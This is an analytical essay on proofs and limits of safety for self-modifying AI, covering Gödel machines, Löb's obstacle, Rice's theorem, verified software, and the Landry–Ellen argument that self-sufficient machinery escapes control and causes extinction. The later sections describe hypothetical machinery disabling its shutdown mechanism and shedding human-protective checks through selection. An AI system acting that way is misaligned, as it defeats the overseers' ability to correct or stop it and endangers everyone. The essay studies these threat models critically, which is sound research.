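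Suppose the machine earns one point per second and has a million seconds left to run. A rewrite would take 1,000 seconds to install, during which the machine would earn nothing, and would then raise its earnings by 1 per cent. The machine would earn 999,000 × 1.01 = 1,008,990 points instead of 1,000,000, so the rewrite is worth making. With only 50,000 seconds left, it would earn 49,490 points instead of 50,000, so it should keep its current code.

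If the machine leaves its software alone, it keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof must also show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts is therefore the best available, given its axioms and its utility function. The machine has to ignore changes it cannot prove to be improvements. He argues that this is no cause for worry, because people could not do much in such cases either. That seems too strong, since engineers often adopt improvements based on tests.

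The proof can be trusted only if the axioms are true. One axiom might be that the processor moves to the next instruction unless the current one is a jump, which could be false on one of Google's defective chips. The proof also covers only the score given by the utility function. If that function counts a factory's output but not its pollution, a rewrite that doubles both could pass. In a later summary, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher, after which nothing would check later changes.

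### Why every later version would be safe

An assurance argument needs a property that each version passes on to the next. For a program that controls a chemical plant, the property could be that a version never opens a certain valve while the pressure is above 5 bar, and installs a new version only after a checker has accepted a proof that the new version also has this property. The second condition prevents a version from removing the check.

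The argument is then a mathematical induction. Engineers prove that the first version has P, and a version with P installs a successor only after the checker has accepted a proof that the successor also has P. Every version therefore has P. This allows the program to change as long as the standard of proof stays the same. The axioms must also be true, the checker must accept only valid proofs, and no change may bypass the checker. A bit flip in memory violates this last condition because it can change the program without a proof being checked.

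The checker can be far simpler than the machine it checks. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Checking a proof is similarly easier than finding one, and the core of the proof assistant HOL Light, which has to be correct for its proofs to be trustworthy, is only about 400 lines long. This supports the optimists in the 2024 exchange, because a more intelligent machine could find proofs for more changes without anyone having to trust its intelligence.

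### Löb's obstacle

A machine has difficulty judging a successor that will make its own decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve successors that use its own standards, as one tile follows another across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as how the first agent can trust later ones to keep goals similar to its own.

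Suppose agent A acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule. A cannot check B's future actions one by one, because B will face situations that A has never met. A would like to reason as follows:

- B will act only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
- Whatever T proves is true.
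- Therefore B's actions will be safe.

A cannot prove the middle step. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S. Let S be "0 = 1". If T could prove that its own proofs are always right, it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true". By Löb's theorem, T could then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A therefore can't approve B on these grounds, even though B uses the same standard as A.

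An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Starting from a formal system T, let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. After a hundred generations, its descendants use T and can approve no more successors in this way.

Benja Fallenstein proposed getting around this by leaving the number unspecified. Every agent then uses the same written rules, but the guarantee covers only a finite, unknown number of steps. Herreshoff found an endless sequence of systems in which each can prove the next one trustworthy. Agents that use these systems can put off a task forever, because each may expect its successor to do it.

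Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with agents that maximise expected utility. One of these agents chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for everything it might observe. The policy can already include whatever the agent would do after rewriting itself, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewrite itself.

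A more realistic agent chooses each action as it comes up, and it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, it does best to press red this time too. An agent like this could gain by rewriting itself, so Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent faces no such problems.

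The authors call their results mathematical sketches. The proofs assume that an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, so they leave out one of the most common reasons to rewrite a program, which is to make it faster. They also cover only changes the agent wants to make, but an agent with no wish to alter its goals could still lose them through a fault.

Löb's theorem is less of a problem for the chemical plant. A version of the plant's program can prove that its successor still contains the checker, because this is a fact about the successor's code. It does not have to prove that the checker's logic is sound, because people take that on trust, as they do for any system of mathematics. The program then cannot adopt a stronger logic without human approval, but this is a small limitation for a safety system.

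### Rice's theorem

Even with a sound logic, the machine cannot always find out whether a change is safe. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends on what a program computes rather than how its code is written.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing. In outline:

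1. Suppose there were an algorithm that could always tell whether a program will ever open a certain valve.
2. Take any program X. Build a new program that first runs X, with no access to the valve, and opens the valve if X finishes.
3. The new program opens the valve if X finishes, and otherwise never does.
4. The algorithm could therefore tell, for every X, whether X will ever finish.
5. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one could, somebody could write a program that asks the algorithm about itself and then does the opposite of the answer.

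The same construction works for other properties if a different action replaces opening the valve. X can be simple. For example, it could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that no such number exists (Goldbach's conjecture), but nobody has proved it. So nobody knows for certain whether this very short program would ever open the valve.

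### Whether the theorem rules out safe superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this construction in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, but with an action that harms people instead of opening a valve. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, with input as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that no algorithm can contain every such machine. They set aside formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, because it works only for restricted kinds of program. They think a machine with those restrictions could not help with problems such as epidemics and poverty.

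*Superintelligence cannot be contained* reaches a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It acknowledges that Turing's result does not make every program unpredictable, and that an approximate test could have an error rate as small as desired, though not zero. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes the main objection. Nobody needs a test that works on arbitrary programs, because engineers can study the particular program they intend to run and design it to be easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

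One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports the objection. They discuss the "busy beaver" problem, the search for very simple machines that do as much as possible before stopping. They report that about 40 machines with five internal states seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, produced a computer-checked proof that settled whether each five-state machine eventually stops, although the general problem remains undecidable.

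The assumption that the machine can run any program also does not rule out proving particular limits on it. An operating system runs whatever program its user installs, and people can still prove that those programs cannot write to one another's memory without permission. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable, but a system can be unpredictable in most respects and still have one particular limit that is proven. That limit may not be enough to protect people, since a program confined to its own memory can still send harmful advice.

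### Software with proofs

The strongest evidence that proofs are practical is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that is in use today. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code follow their specification for every possible input. Testing had found 16 defects, and work on the proof then found another 144. The whole effort took about 20 person-years, including building tools.

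CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. It comes with a proof that the translation preserves the source code's behavior. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in the parts with proofs.

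They did find an error that the proof did not rule out, because its model of the processor left out a limit on the size of numbers. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction had room only for numbers down to −32,768. The assembler, a separate program, caught the error.

These programs stay fixed between proofs, so they show only that the first step of the induction is feasible. Later steps vary enormously in the effort they take. When Klein's team added a function to the seL4 kernel that combined existing ones, the programming took a day and the new proof less than a week. Updating the proof for a feature that affected many parts of the kernel took one and a half to two person-years. A machine that learned every minute would have to find its proofs much faster, or confine its learning to parts that the proof does not depend on.

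*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI from the start so that it can be proved to have a desired property. Developers would begin with a finite set of parts that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could also pass each output through a "judge" program and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

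They also want a guarantee that the AI will stop, because a judge cannot assess an output that never arrives. A neural network does a fixed amount of work for each output, but an agent that runs one in a loop may go on forever. They would add a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), suggests allowing about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to study each one.

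Their claim that stopping makes other properties decidable holds only if the number of possible inputs is also finite. For example, a program could take a number n and check whether the nth even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It would always stop, but deciding whether it would ever report an exception again means settling Goldbach's conjecture. If the number of inputs is finite, one could in principle check them all, although an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. Compulsory stopping also suits a self-maintaining machine badly, because a machine that worked in fixed periods and waited for someone to restart it would depend on people.

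### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which he represents as a rule that turns each program into its successor. A program keeps its safety status if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Under certain conditions on the rule, some programs keep their safety status and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it does.

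From this he concludes that even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. But his proof shows only that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, including those whose safety is unknown. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change removes every answer except the one for input 0. This change makes every safe program unsafe, so for programs known to be safe, an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is correct.

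The general claim still holds, as a different example shows. Suppose a program is safe if it returns 0 for input 0, and a change makes it return for input 0 whatever it used to return for input 1. The changed program is safe only if the old one returned 0 for input 1. We can't infer that from the old program's safety, and no algorithm can determine it for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe. He regards such a system as narrow AI. But a controller could rewrite its plans every day and still send every command through the same limiter. Its behaviour might never settle, but it would never exceed the limit. He accepts that his theorem may not apply to a machine that can make only a restricted set of changes, though he thinks such a machine would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

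He also proves that a checker that looks only at a finite sample of behaviour can keep approving bad versions of a program forever. The hundredth version might behave well on the first hundred tests and badly on the next one, and so might every later version. This is a good reason to distrust tests of a changing system, but the proof doesn't apply to checkers that read the code. Such a checker can confirm that a program that prints 0 for every input will never print 1.

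His argument about supervisors has a similar weakness. If an AGI has to supply the proofs, a small fixed checker can supervise it. This is a counterexample to his claim that any adequate supervisor of an AGI must itself be an AGI, which would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. He is right to warn about timing, however, because a machine that starts running a new version before the check is complete acts for a while without any assurance.

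### Safe changes that the checker refuses

A checker can deal with an undecidable problem by rejecting every change it cannot prove safe. It then never approves an unsafe change, but Rice's theorem guarantees that it will also reject some safe ones. Linux already takes this approach in a limited area, its eBPF system, which lets administrators load small programs into the running core of the operating system. A verifier first examines the paths through each program and rejects any program that it cannot show will finish and use only permitted memory. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite safe code until the verifier accepts it.

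The eBPF verifier has had bugs too. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul showed that it miscalculated the possible range of certain numbers, so an ordinary user could load a harmful program and take control of the computer. This method therefore depends on a sound corrector as much as the earlier ones do. A proof checker is smaller than the eBPF verifier and easier to get right, but every later version of the machine would depend on it.

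Rejecting changes that haven't been proved safe is a good policy only if the machine can safely stay as it is. The policy is therefore easier to apply to self-learning, where a program can wait for a better proof, than to self-maintenance. When a factory's pressure sensor is wearing out, for example, keeping the old sensor also becomes dangerous. If the factory can't prove the replacement safe in time, it needs a safe way to shut down or someone else to fix it.

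### Risk over a million changes

If each change has an independent probability p of destroying the safety property, the property survives n changes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of one in a million per change, the property has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million changes, and that chance approaches zero as the changes continue.

Long-run failure is not inevitable if later changes are safer than earlier ones. What matters is whether the sum of all the risks is finite. The chance of failure can never exceed that sum, even if the risks are not independent. The table compares three cases, assuming independence:

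| Risk of the kth change | Chance of surviving a million changes | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 every time | 37% | 0 |
| 0.01/k | 87% | 0 |
| 0.01/k² | 98.4% | 98.4% |

In the second case the risk falls steadily, but not fast enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. In the third case, nearly all the danger lies in the first few changes. Tests alone could hardly show that a machine fits the third case. The risk from the thousandth change would have to be one in 100 million, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 million representative trials without a failure.

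Proofs alter the calculation because all the changes depend on the same checker and axioms. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that these contain a flaw that would let a dangerous change through. Even if the machine is sure to find any such flaw eventually, its chance of staying safe never falls below 99 per cent, however many changes it makes. If each of 1,000 changes had its own independent 1 per cent risk, the chance would be about 0.004 per cent. Shared causes of failure make backups less reliable, but here they limit the total risk.

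Each change still carries some risk, because a processor fault could make the checker accept a bad proof. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the proof on several different machines. A larger problem is that the axioms may be true today but false in fifty years, when the machine or its surroundings have changed.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the specification gap

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out a general framework for proofs about AI. In this framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the model. For the imaginary water heater, the model would cover how water warms up and how cold the supply might be, and the specification would be the 90 °C limit.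 The proof could also give an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof can cover only a model of the physical world, that measurements are never exact, and that the most feared dangers are too complex to model. Proving that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, would require a model of the human body far better than any that exists. He also doubts that AI will make such modelling much easier before the dangers arrive.

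The framework does not require a perfect model. A model can include a range of possibilities, as when engineers prove the heater safe for every supply temperature between 0 and 30 °C. Run-time assurance can hand control to a simple backup if the model's predictions fail. People can also choose a narrower specification. It may be impossible to prove that a DNA-synthesis machine will never contribute to harm, but feasible to prove that it makes only sequences on an approved list. Biologists would then have to use ordinary evidence to judge whether the listed sequences are safe.

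This answers part of Dickson's objection, but the final figure must still include the chance that the model is wrong. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the total risk could be about 1 per cent. In 2018, for instance, researchers revealed the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, through which many processors leaked private data. seL4's proofs remained valid but did not cover this danger, because their model of the hardware did not include such leaks.

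*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that if a machine acts on the whole world, its model of the world also has to fit inside that world. The model therefore has to leave things out.

Proofs have become much easier to produce. In 2025 Zhe Ye and colleagues published VERINA, a set of programming tasks in the proof language Lean. The best model in their first tests wrote correct code for 61 per cent of the tasks and a correct specification for 51 per cent, but it found a proof on the first attempt for fewer than 4 per cent. In early 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported that Claude had converted the widely used compression library zlib into Lean with little human guidance. The result included a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

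AI is well suited to finding proofs because a checker can grade every attempt automatically, but no similar checker can establish that a specification captures what people want. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in late 2025 that AI would make verification common and that writing specifications would become the difficult part. The essential requirement for zlib fits in one sentence, but requiring a self-sufficient economy to leave the world fit for people would take agreed definitions and measurements that do not exist.

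## The argument that self-sufficient learning machinery cannot be controlled

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, argues that even if designers could perfectly specify a safe machine economy, and build one that met the specification on its first day, it would still end up killing everyone. Will Petillo condensed this argument into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Remmelt Ellen helped edit for accuracy. Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is true. He wanted only to show that it is plausible, and he became less sceptical as he came to understand it better.

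### The nine steps and the two claims

The argument treats a superintelligence that maintains itself as a population of parts, from programs and chips to whole factories. In outline:

1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Because of such effects, some new parts will promote growth more than the system intended.
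4. Selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the original goals.
5. Holding this selection back takes more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, the parts that best serve their own needs replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The machinery therefore eventually destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values its makers gave it.

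Steps three to six might look like this. A program that distributes electricity among factories keeps learning from new data. One copy happens to learn a rule that slightly favours factories that make the kind of processor it runs on. Those factories build more processors, each of which runs a copy of the program, so the rule spreads. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the program having a goal of its own.

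Ellen contrasts substrate-needs convergence with instrumental convergence, a better-known argument that almost any goal gives a planning AI reasons to acquire resources. Substrate-needs convergence concerns which parts last and multiply, whether or not anything planned for them to.

Ellen makes two claims about such machinery, and they need different evidence. The first, uncontainability, is that nobody can soundly guarantee that the long-term chance of human extinction stays below an acceptable limit. The second, convergence, is that this chance approaches certainty. A machine might carry a total extinction risk of 1 per cent, however long it runs, without anyone being able to prove it. It would be uncontainable in Ellen's sense, although people would very probably survive it.

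Ellen thinks the inability to contain such machinery is reason enough never to build it. That view is reasonable when everyone's lives are at risk, and it doesn't depend on selection, but the claim of convergence requires all nine steps.

### Limits at each stage of control

Ellen suggests limits at each of his five stages of control. He poses most of them as questions for researchers and doesn't calculate how much control each one rules out.

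| Stage | A limit Ellen raises | Why it may not be decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors are local, and noise hides weak signals from far away. | An effect strong enough to harm people is often strong enough to measure, if somebody looks for it. |
| Model | The machinery's interactions with society and nature may be too complex for any model it can hold. | A model can leave out whatever doesn't change the outcome. |
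| Simulate | Some processes have no shortcut, and in chaotic ones small errors grow exponentially. | Frequent measurement can replace a long forecast. |
| Compare | Weighing many kinds of effect resembles the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable load within a weight limit), which has no known fast exact solution. | Fast methods for that problem can come within any chosen percentage of the best answer. |
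| Correct | Signals take time to process, and actuators reach only part of the world. | A delay is fatal only if the harm becomes irreversible in the meantime. |

Petillo focuses on simulation. He asks whether the world is more like a gas, whose pressure is predictable because the motions of its atoms average out, or like three bodies orbiting each other, where tiny errors in a forecast keep growing. If it is more like the three bodies, he suggests, no AI can model its own effects well enough to control them.

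But chaos limits prediction much more than it limits control. Suppose an error in a machine's position doubles every day. An error of 1 millimetre becomes about a kilometre after 20 days, and a sensor a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only ten days. A controller that measures the position every day and moves the machine back to within 1 millimetre keeps the error within 2 millimetres. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) uses this reasoning against the assumption that an AI's values must be perfect before it starts improving itself. Its example is a rocket, which would miss its target if nobody corrected its course after launch.

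Petillo's own example also has an engineering answer. The James Webb Space Telescope's orbit under the pull of the Sun and the Earth is unstable, so a small error would eventually carry it away. Its operators correct this with small thruster burns about every three weeks. This works because they know where the telescope should be and its thrusters are strong enough to push it back, whereas nobody has a comparable reference path for an economy.

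### What the law of requisite variety proves

Ellen also cites the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. Suppose that a disturbance can take D forms, that a controller has R responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then even the best controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R.

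For example, a machine part can slip by any whole number of millimetres from 0 to 8, which makes nine possible disturbances. The controller can push it back by 0, 3 or 6 millimetres. If the part slips by 7, a push of 6 leaves it 1 millimetre out. Even if the controller always chooses the best push, the part can end up 0, 1 or 2 millimetres out. That leaves three possible outcomes, which is the nine disturbances divided by the three pushes.

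Whether this limit matters depends on the tolerance. If the part works anywhere within 2 millimetres of its place, three responses are enough. If it has to be exactly in place, the controller needs either nine responses or a second adjustment of 0, 1 or 2 millimetres after the first. Two rounds of three choices give nine combinations, so a controller with time for several rounds can make up for having few responses in each.

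Some controllers also avoid the law's condition that different disturbances lead to different outcomes, because they use one response that works against many disturbances. A hospital steriliser doesn't have to recognise thousands of strains of bacteria, because very hot steam kills all of them. Similarly, an operator can wipe a computer and reinstall its software without knowing what went wrong. But wiping a learning system destroys everything useful it had learned.

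*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accepts that no system ever has enough variety for every disturbance, and concludes that being in control cannot mean controlling every component all the time. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues that the variety a controller has to cover is bounded, because it need only cover what the system actually does. The paper measures this as

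V = log₂(1 + MS),

where M is the number of tasks open to the system and S is the share it can do. With 1,000 tasks and a share of one-half, V is about 9 bits, and it cannot exceed 10 bits even if the system masters every task. This is reassuring for a system with a fixed range of tasks. But Ellen's machinery keeps finding new ones, so M has no obvious upper limit.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cites Ashby's law and a related result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gains by measuring a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could without measuring. Both results describe what control requires, but neither specifies how much control is needed for safety. Ashby hoped that recognising the limit set by his law would lead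 scientists to new strategies for complex systems.

### Step five

If people accept that control is always incomplete, the argument depends on step five, which claims that the control needed exceeds the control possible. Petillo adds that this gap is a difference in kind, so giving the AI more resources to monitor itself would not help. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI cannot be "fully controlled". Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, reaches a similar conclusion about complete control, which she defines as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Even if both are right, that doesn't establish step five, since airliners aren't under complete control either.

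Ellen supports the step with what he calls a fundamental inequality. A controller can act only on effects that it can detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct. Selection acts through every physical effect that helps a part last or multiply, including effects that nobody has noticed. The second set is far larger than the first, so Ellen concludes that control must fail.

The comparison of sizes seems correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Bacteria can mutate in an enormous number of ways, and the steriliser still works because no bacterium that reaches it survives long enough to pass on a mutation. Control depends on how fast harmful variants multiply and how fast something removes them.

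A second argument is that adding intelligence makes the problem worse. More intelligence takes more components, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. Ten parts can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and 20 parts can form 1,048,555. Engineers deal with this by limiting which parts can affect each other. A thousand parts that all interact freely make 499,500 pairs. Dividing them into 100 modules of ten that interact only as wholes leaves 9,450 pairs to check. Ellen could answer that heat, vibration and wear spread across module boundaries. That is true, and engineers fit fans and shock absorbers for this reason, but it also means that no diagram of a machine lists all its interactions.

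Petillo wrote that proving step five was beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, the reply did not include one. It warned that the proof might use an unfamiliar analytical language, and asked readers to understand the shape of the argument before considering how to formalise it. Ellen's main essay also omits the formal reasoning, partly for brevity. Ellen points out that a correct proof can take years to explain. Even so, other people cannot treat a result as established until they can check it.

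In June 2025 several of the people involved met in Louisville for the three-day *Limits to Control Workshop*. The programme included a session by Landry and a talk by Anders Sandberg, a futurist formerly at Oxford University, on whether any of the theoretical limits to control "actually tell us anything". The organisers promised to add summaries and other results to their page afterwards, but it lists none. The page's reading list includes a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, which doesn't seem to have appeared. About three weeks after the workshop, Remmelt Ellen's *Limits to Control* still described impossibility theorems as something the field aims to discover and verify. Step five is therefore best treated as a conjecture.

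A proof would have to measure the control needed and the control possible in the same units, then show that the control needed is greater for every possible design. One commenter on Ellen's essay observed that toy worlds in which a controller succeeds are easy to imagine, and asked what feature of the real world makes success impossible for every mind. Ellen answered that the control needed exceeds the control possible, and said that critics would first have to show that selection is simple enough for the machinery to model.

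Anyone who wants to build self-sufficient learning machinery ought to show that it is safe, just as an aircraft manufacturer does for its planes. The burden of proof also falls on anyone who claims that such machinery must cause extinction.

### What selection needs

Selection works on machines in the same way as on animals, as long as they vary, the variation affects how many copies they leave, and the copies inherit it. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these conditions:

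Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is some trait of a part, w is the number of copies the part leaves, and a bar marks an average. The left side is the change in the trait's average from one round of copying to the next. The first term on the right is selection, which is positive if parts with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes during copying, such as mutations and repairs.

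Suppose ten of 100 copies of the electricity program have the rule that favours their own processors. Let z be 1 for those ten and 0 for the others. In each round an ordinary program leaves one copy and a program with the rule leaves 1.1 on average, so w̄ is 1.01. The selection term is 0.009/1.01, or about 0.9 percentage points, and the rule's share rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent.

If a checker compares new copies with a stored original and restores one in ten of those that have the rule, the second term becomes −0.011/1.01, or about −1.1 percentage points. The two terms then add up to −0.2 points, so the rule's share falls to 9.8 per cent even though selection still favours it.

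The equation holds for any population, but it predicts nothing without numerical values for its terms. It supports Landry's point that selection needs no intention and can't be dismissed by argument, but it also allows correction to outweigh selection. If factories made every new part from a fixed design, new parts would not inherit accidental differences from earlier ones, so selection among parts could not accumulate changes.

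### How much removal stops a variant

A simple model shows how much correction would be enough. Suppose a variant leaves 1 + s times as many copies per cycle as an ordinary part, and the controller finds and removes each copy with probability d. The variant multiplies by (1 + s)(1 − d) per cycle relative to ordinary parts, so it spreads only if

(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1.

If the copies have a growth advantage of 10 per cent, a controller can stop their number from growing by removing 9.1 per cent of them per cycle, so it can miss nine copies out of ten and still succeed.

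| Growth advantage per cycle | Removal rate that stops the variant | Cycles to grow from one part in a million to half, with no removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 13,800 |
| 1% | 1% | 1,390 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 145 |
| 100% | 50% | 20 |

New variants keep appearing, but that need not defeat the controller either. If ten new copies with a 10 per cent advantage arise in each cycle and the controller removes 20 per cent of all such copies, their number levels off at about 83, so they persist but do not take over.

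The model assumes that the controller is equally likely to catch every copy. Ellen's best argument is that it won't be, because a method that removes the variants it recognises leaves the others to multiply. Suppose a million copies have a rule that gives them a 10 per cent growth advantage per cycle. The checker removes half of the recognisable copies each cycle, but one copy in a hundred is in a form it never recognises. After 50 cycles the recognisable copies are gone, while the 10,000 unrecognised ones have become about 1.17 million. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in much the same way.

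For this to threaten people, a variant has to escape detection, pass its advantage on to its copies, and do serious harm. Many variants would not meet all three conditions. Wear in a bearing is not inherited unless the bearing helps to make other bearings. A hidden rule that makes a program run 1 per cent faster may spread everywhere and hurt nobody. A variant that starts to change the climate or take over farmland becomes easier to notice as it grows. If a variant with a 10 per cent advantage becomes visible at 1 per cent of the population, the controller has another 48 cycles before the variant reaches half. That warning is useful only if the controller counts the change as an error, and a controller whose reference values include output but not farmland will record it as success.

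Petillo compares the growing parts to cancer cells. The immune system suppresses most of them, but some resist and kill the body. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better because of its intelligence or worse because of its size. In animals, size alone doesn't determine cancer risk. Elephants have far more cells than people do but seem to die of cancer less often, and they have about 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while people have one.

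Ellen would reply that the comparison supports his argument. Elephants evolved defences against cancer because it kills elephants, while a variant that poisons people may do the machinery no harm. He argues that, for the machinery, the checks that protect people are like a faulty immune system that kills useful gut bacteria, so selection will remove them. If 1 per cent of factories drop these checks and grow 2 per cent faster per cycle as a result, they will make up half of all factories after about 232 cycles unless someone stops them.

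This attack on the corrector is the strongest part of the argument, because it doesn't require any single variant to stay hidden. However, it assumes that factories without the checks can compete freely with the others. The other factories could refuse to supply them or shut them down, and in the model a loss of just over 2 per cent per cycle would be enough. Whether they would depends on how independent the factories are and whether the enforcement itself survives. Ellen gives no reason why every possible arrangement must fail.

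### Foresight, restraint and room elsewhere

Several people who discussed the argument thought an intelligent system would foresee the problem. In the 2024 thread, Dakara imagined a kind villager who is bitten by a werewolf and learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill everyone he loves. Dakara expected the villager to kill himself first, and an AI that truly cared about people to shut itself down for the same reason.

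Landry replied that this assumed an AI that stayed aligned and cared about nothing else. Dakara answered that the post itself had started from an aligned AI. Ellen thought they meant different things by "aligned". He accepted that machinery could begin by pursuing specified goals in certain settings, but not that it could meet all human needs wherever people and the machinery might be. He added that selection might disable the shutdown mechanism before the AI saw any need for it.

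Petillo thought the answer depended on timing. An AI still in a laboratory might only have to convince its operators that building it was a bad idea. If it already ran factories worldwide, shutting down could favor whichever parts were hardest to shut down. Dakara's objection therefore works best before deployment, when it leads to the same conclusion as Ellen's argument, that nobody should build the machinery.

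Other critics doubted that machines would need the Earth. One commenter noted that they would have the rest of the solar system to expand into. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island, arguing that a population doesn't decide anything as a whole and that the machines that stayed behind would be enough to kill everyone. This reply assumes that no authority among the machines could make them leave, which is step five of the argument.

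The same commenter pointed to human societies that restrain themselves for generations. Most Hindus in India regard cows as sacred and do not eat them, although cattle could feed many people. Another participant thought there was an economic reason, since a family with too little land for grazing can still own a cow that wanders and feeds elsewhere. Ellen objected that restraint among machines would have to be virtually 100 per cent to keep people alive. That is true if a few offenders can do irreversible damage before the others stop them, but otherwise much less restraint would be enough, just as laws can work even though people break them every day.

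The commenter thought these considerations might at most make the problem unsolvable in practice, and that claiming logical impossibility weakened a valuable warning. Ellen answered that a problem unsolvable in practice would also justify restricting AI development. That seems right, but showing that it is unsolvable in practice requires evidence about rates and designs, which nobody has yet for such machinery.

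### Whether machines need conditions that kill people

Step seven is weaker than Petillo suggests when he calls it uncontroversial. Ellen's example is that silicon melts only above 1,400 °C, a temperature at which people would burn. But a chip factory keeps that heat inside a furnace while people work in the same building. The example shows that machines can tolerate conditions people can't and that some industrial processes require such conditions, but not that machines need them everywhere. Ellen concedes that machinery can control temperature and pressure locally, and bases his argument on countless other conditions that he says it could not control.

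Sandberg gives a better example of a conflict in Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a podcast episode from July 2025. If humanity used 100 times as much energy as it does now, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about one degree. Energy use that grew by 2 per cent a year would reach that level in about 230 years, and nobody would have to intend any harm. But waste heat is easy to measure and limit, so a controller could handle this danger if someone set the limit and the controller kept to it.

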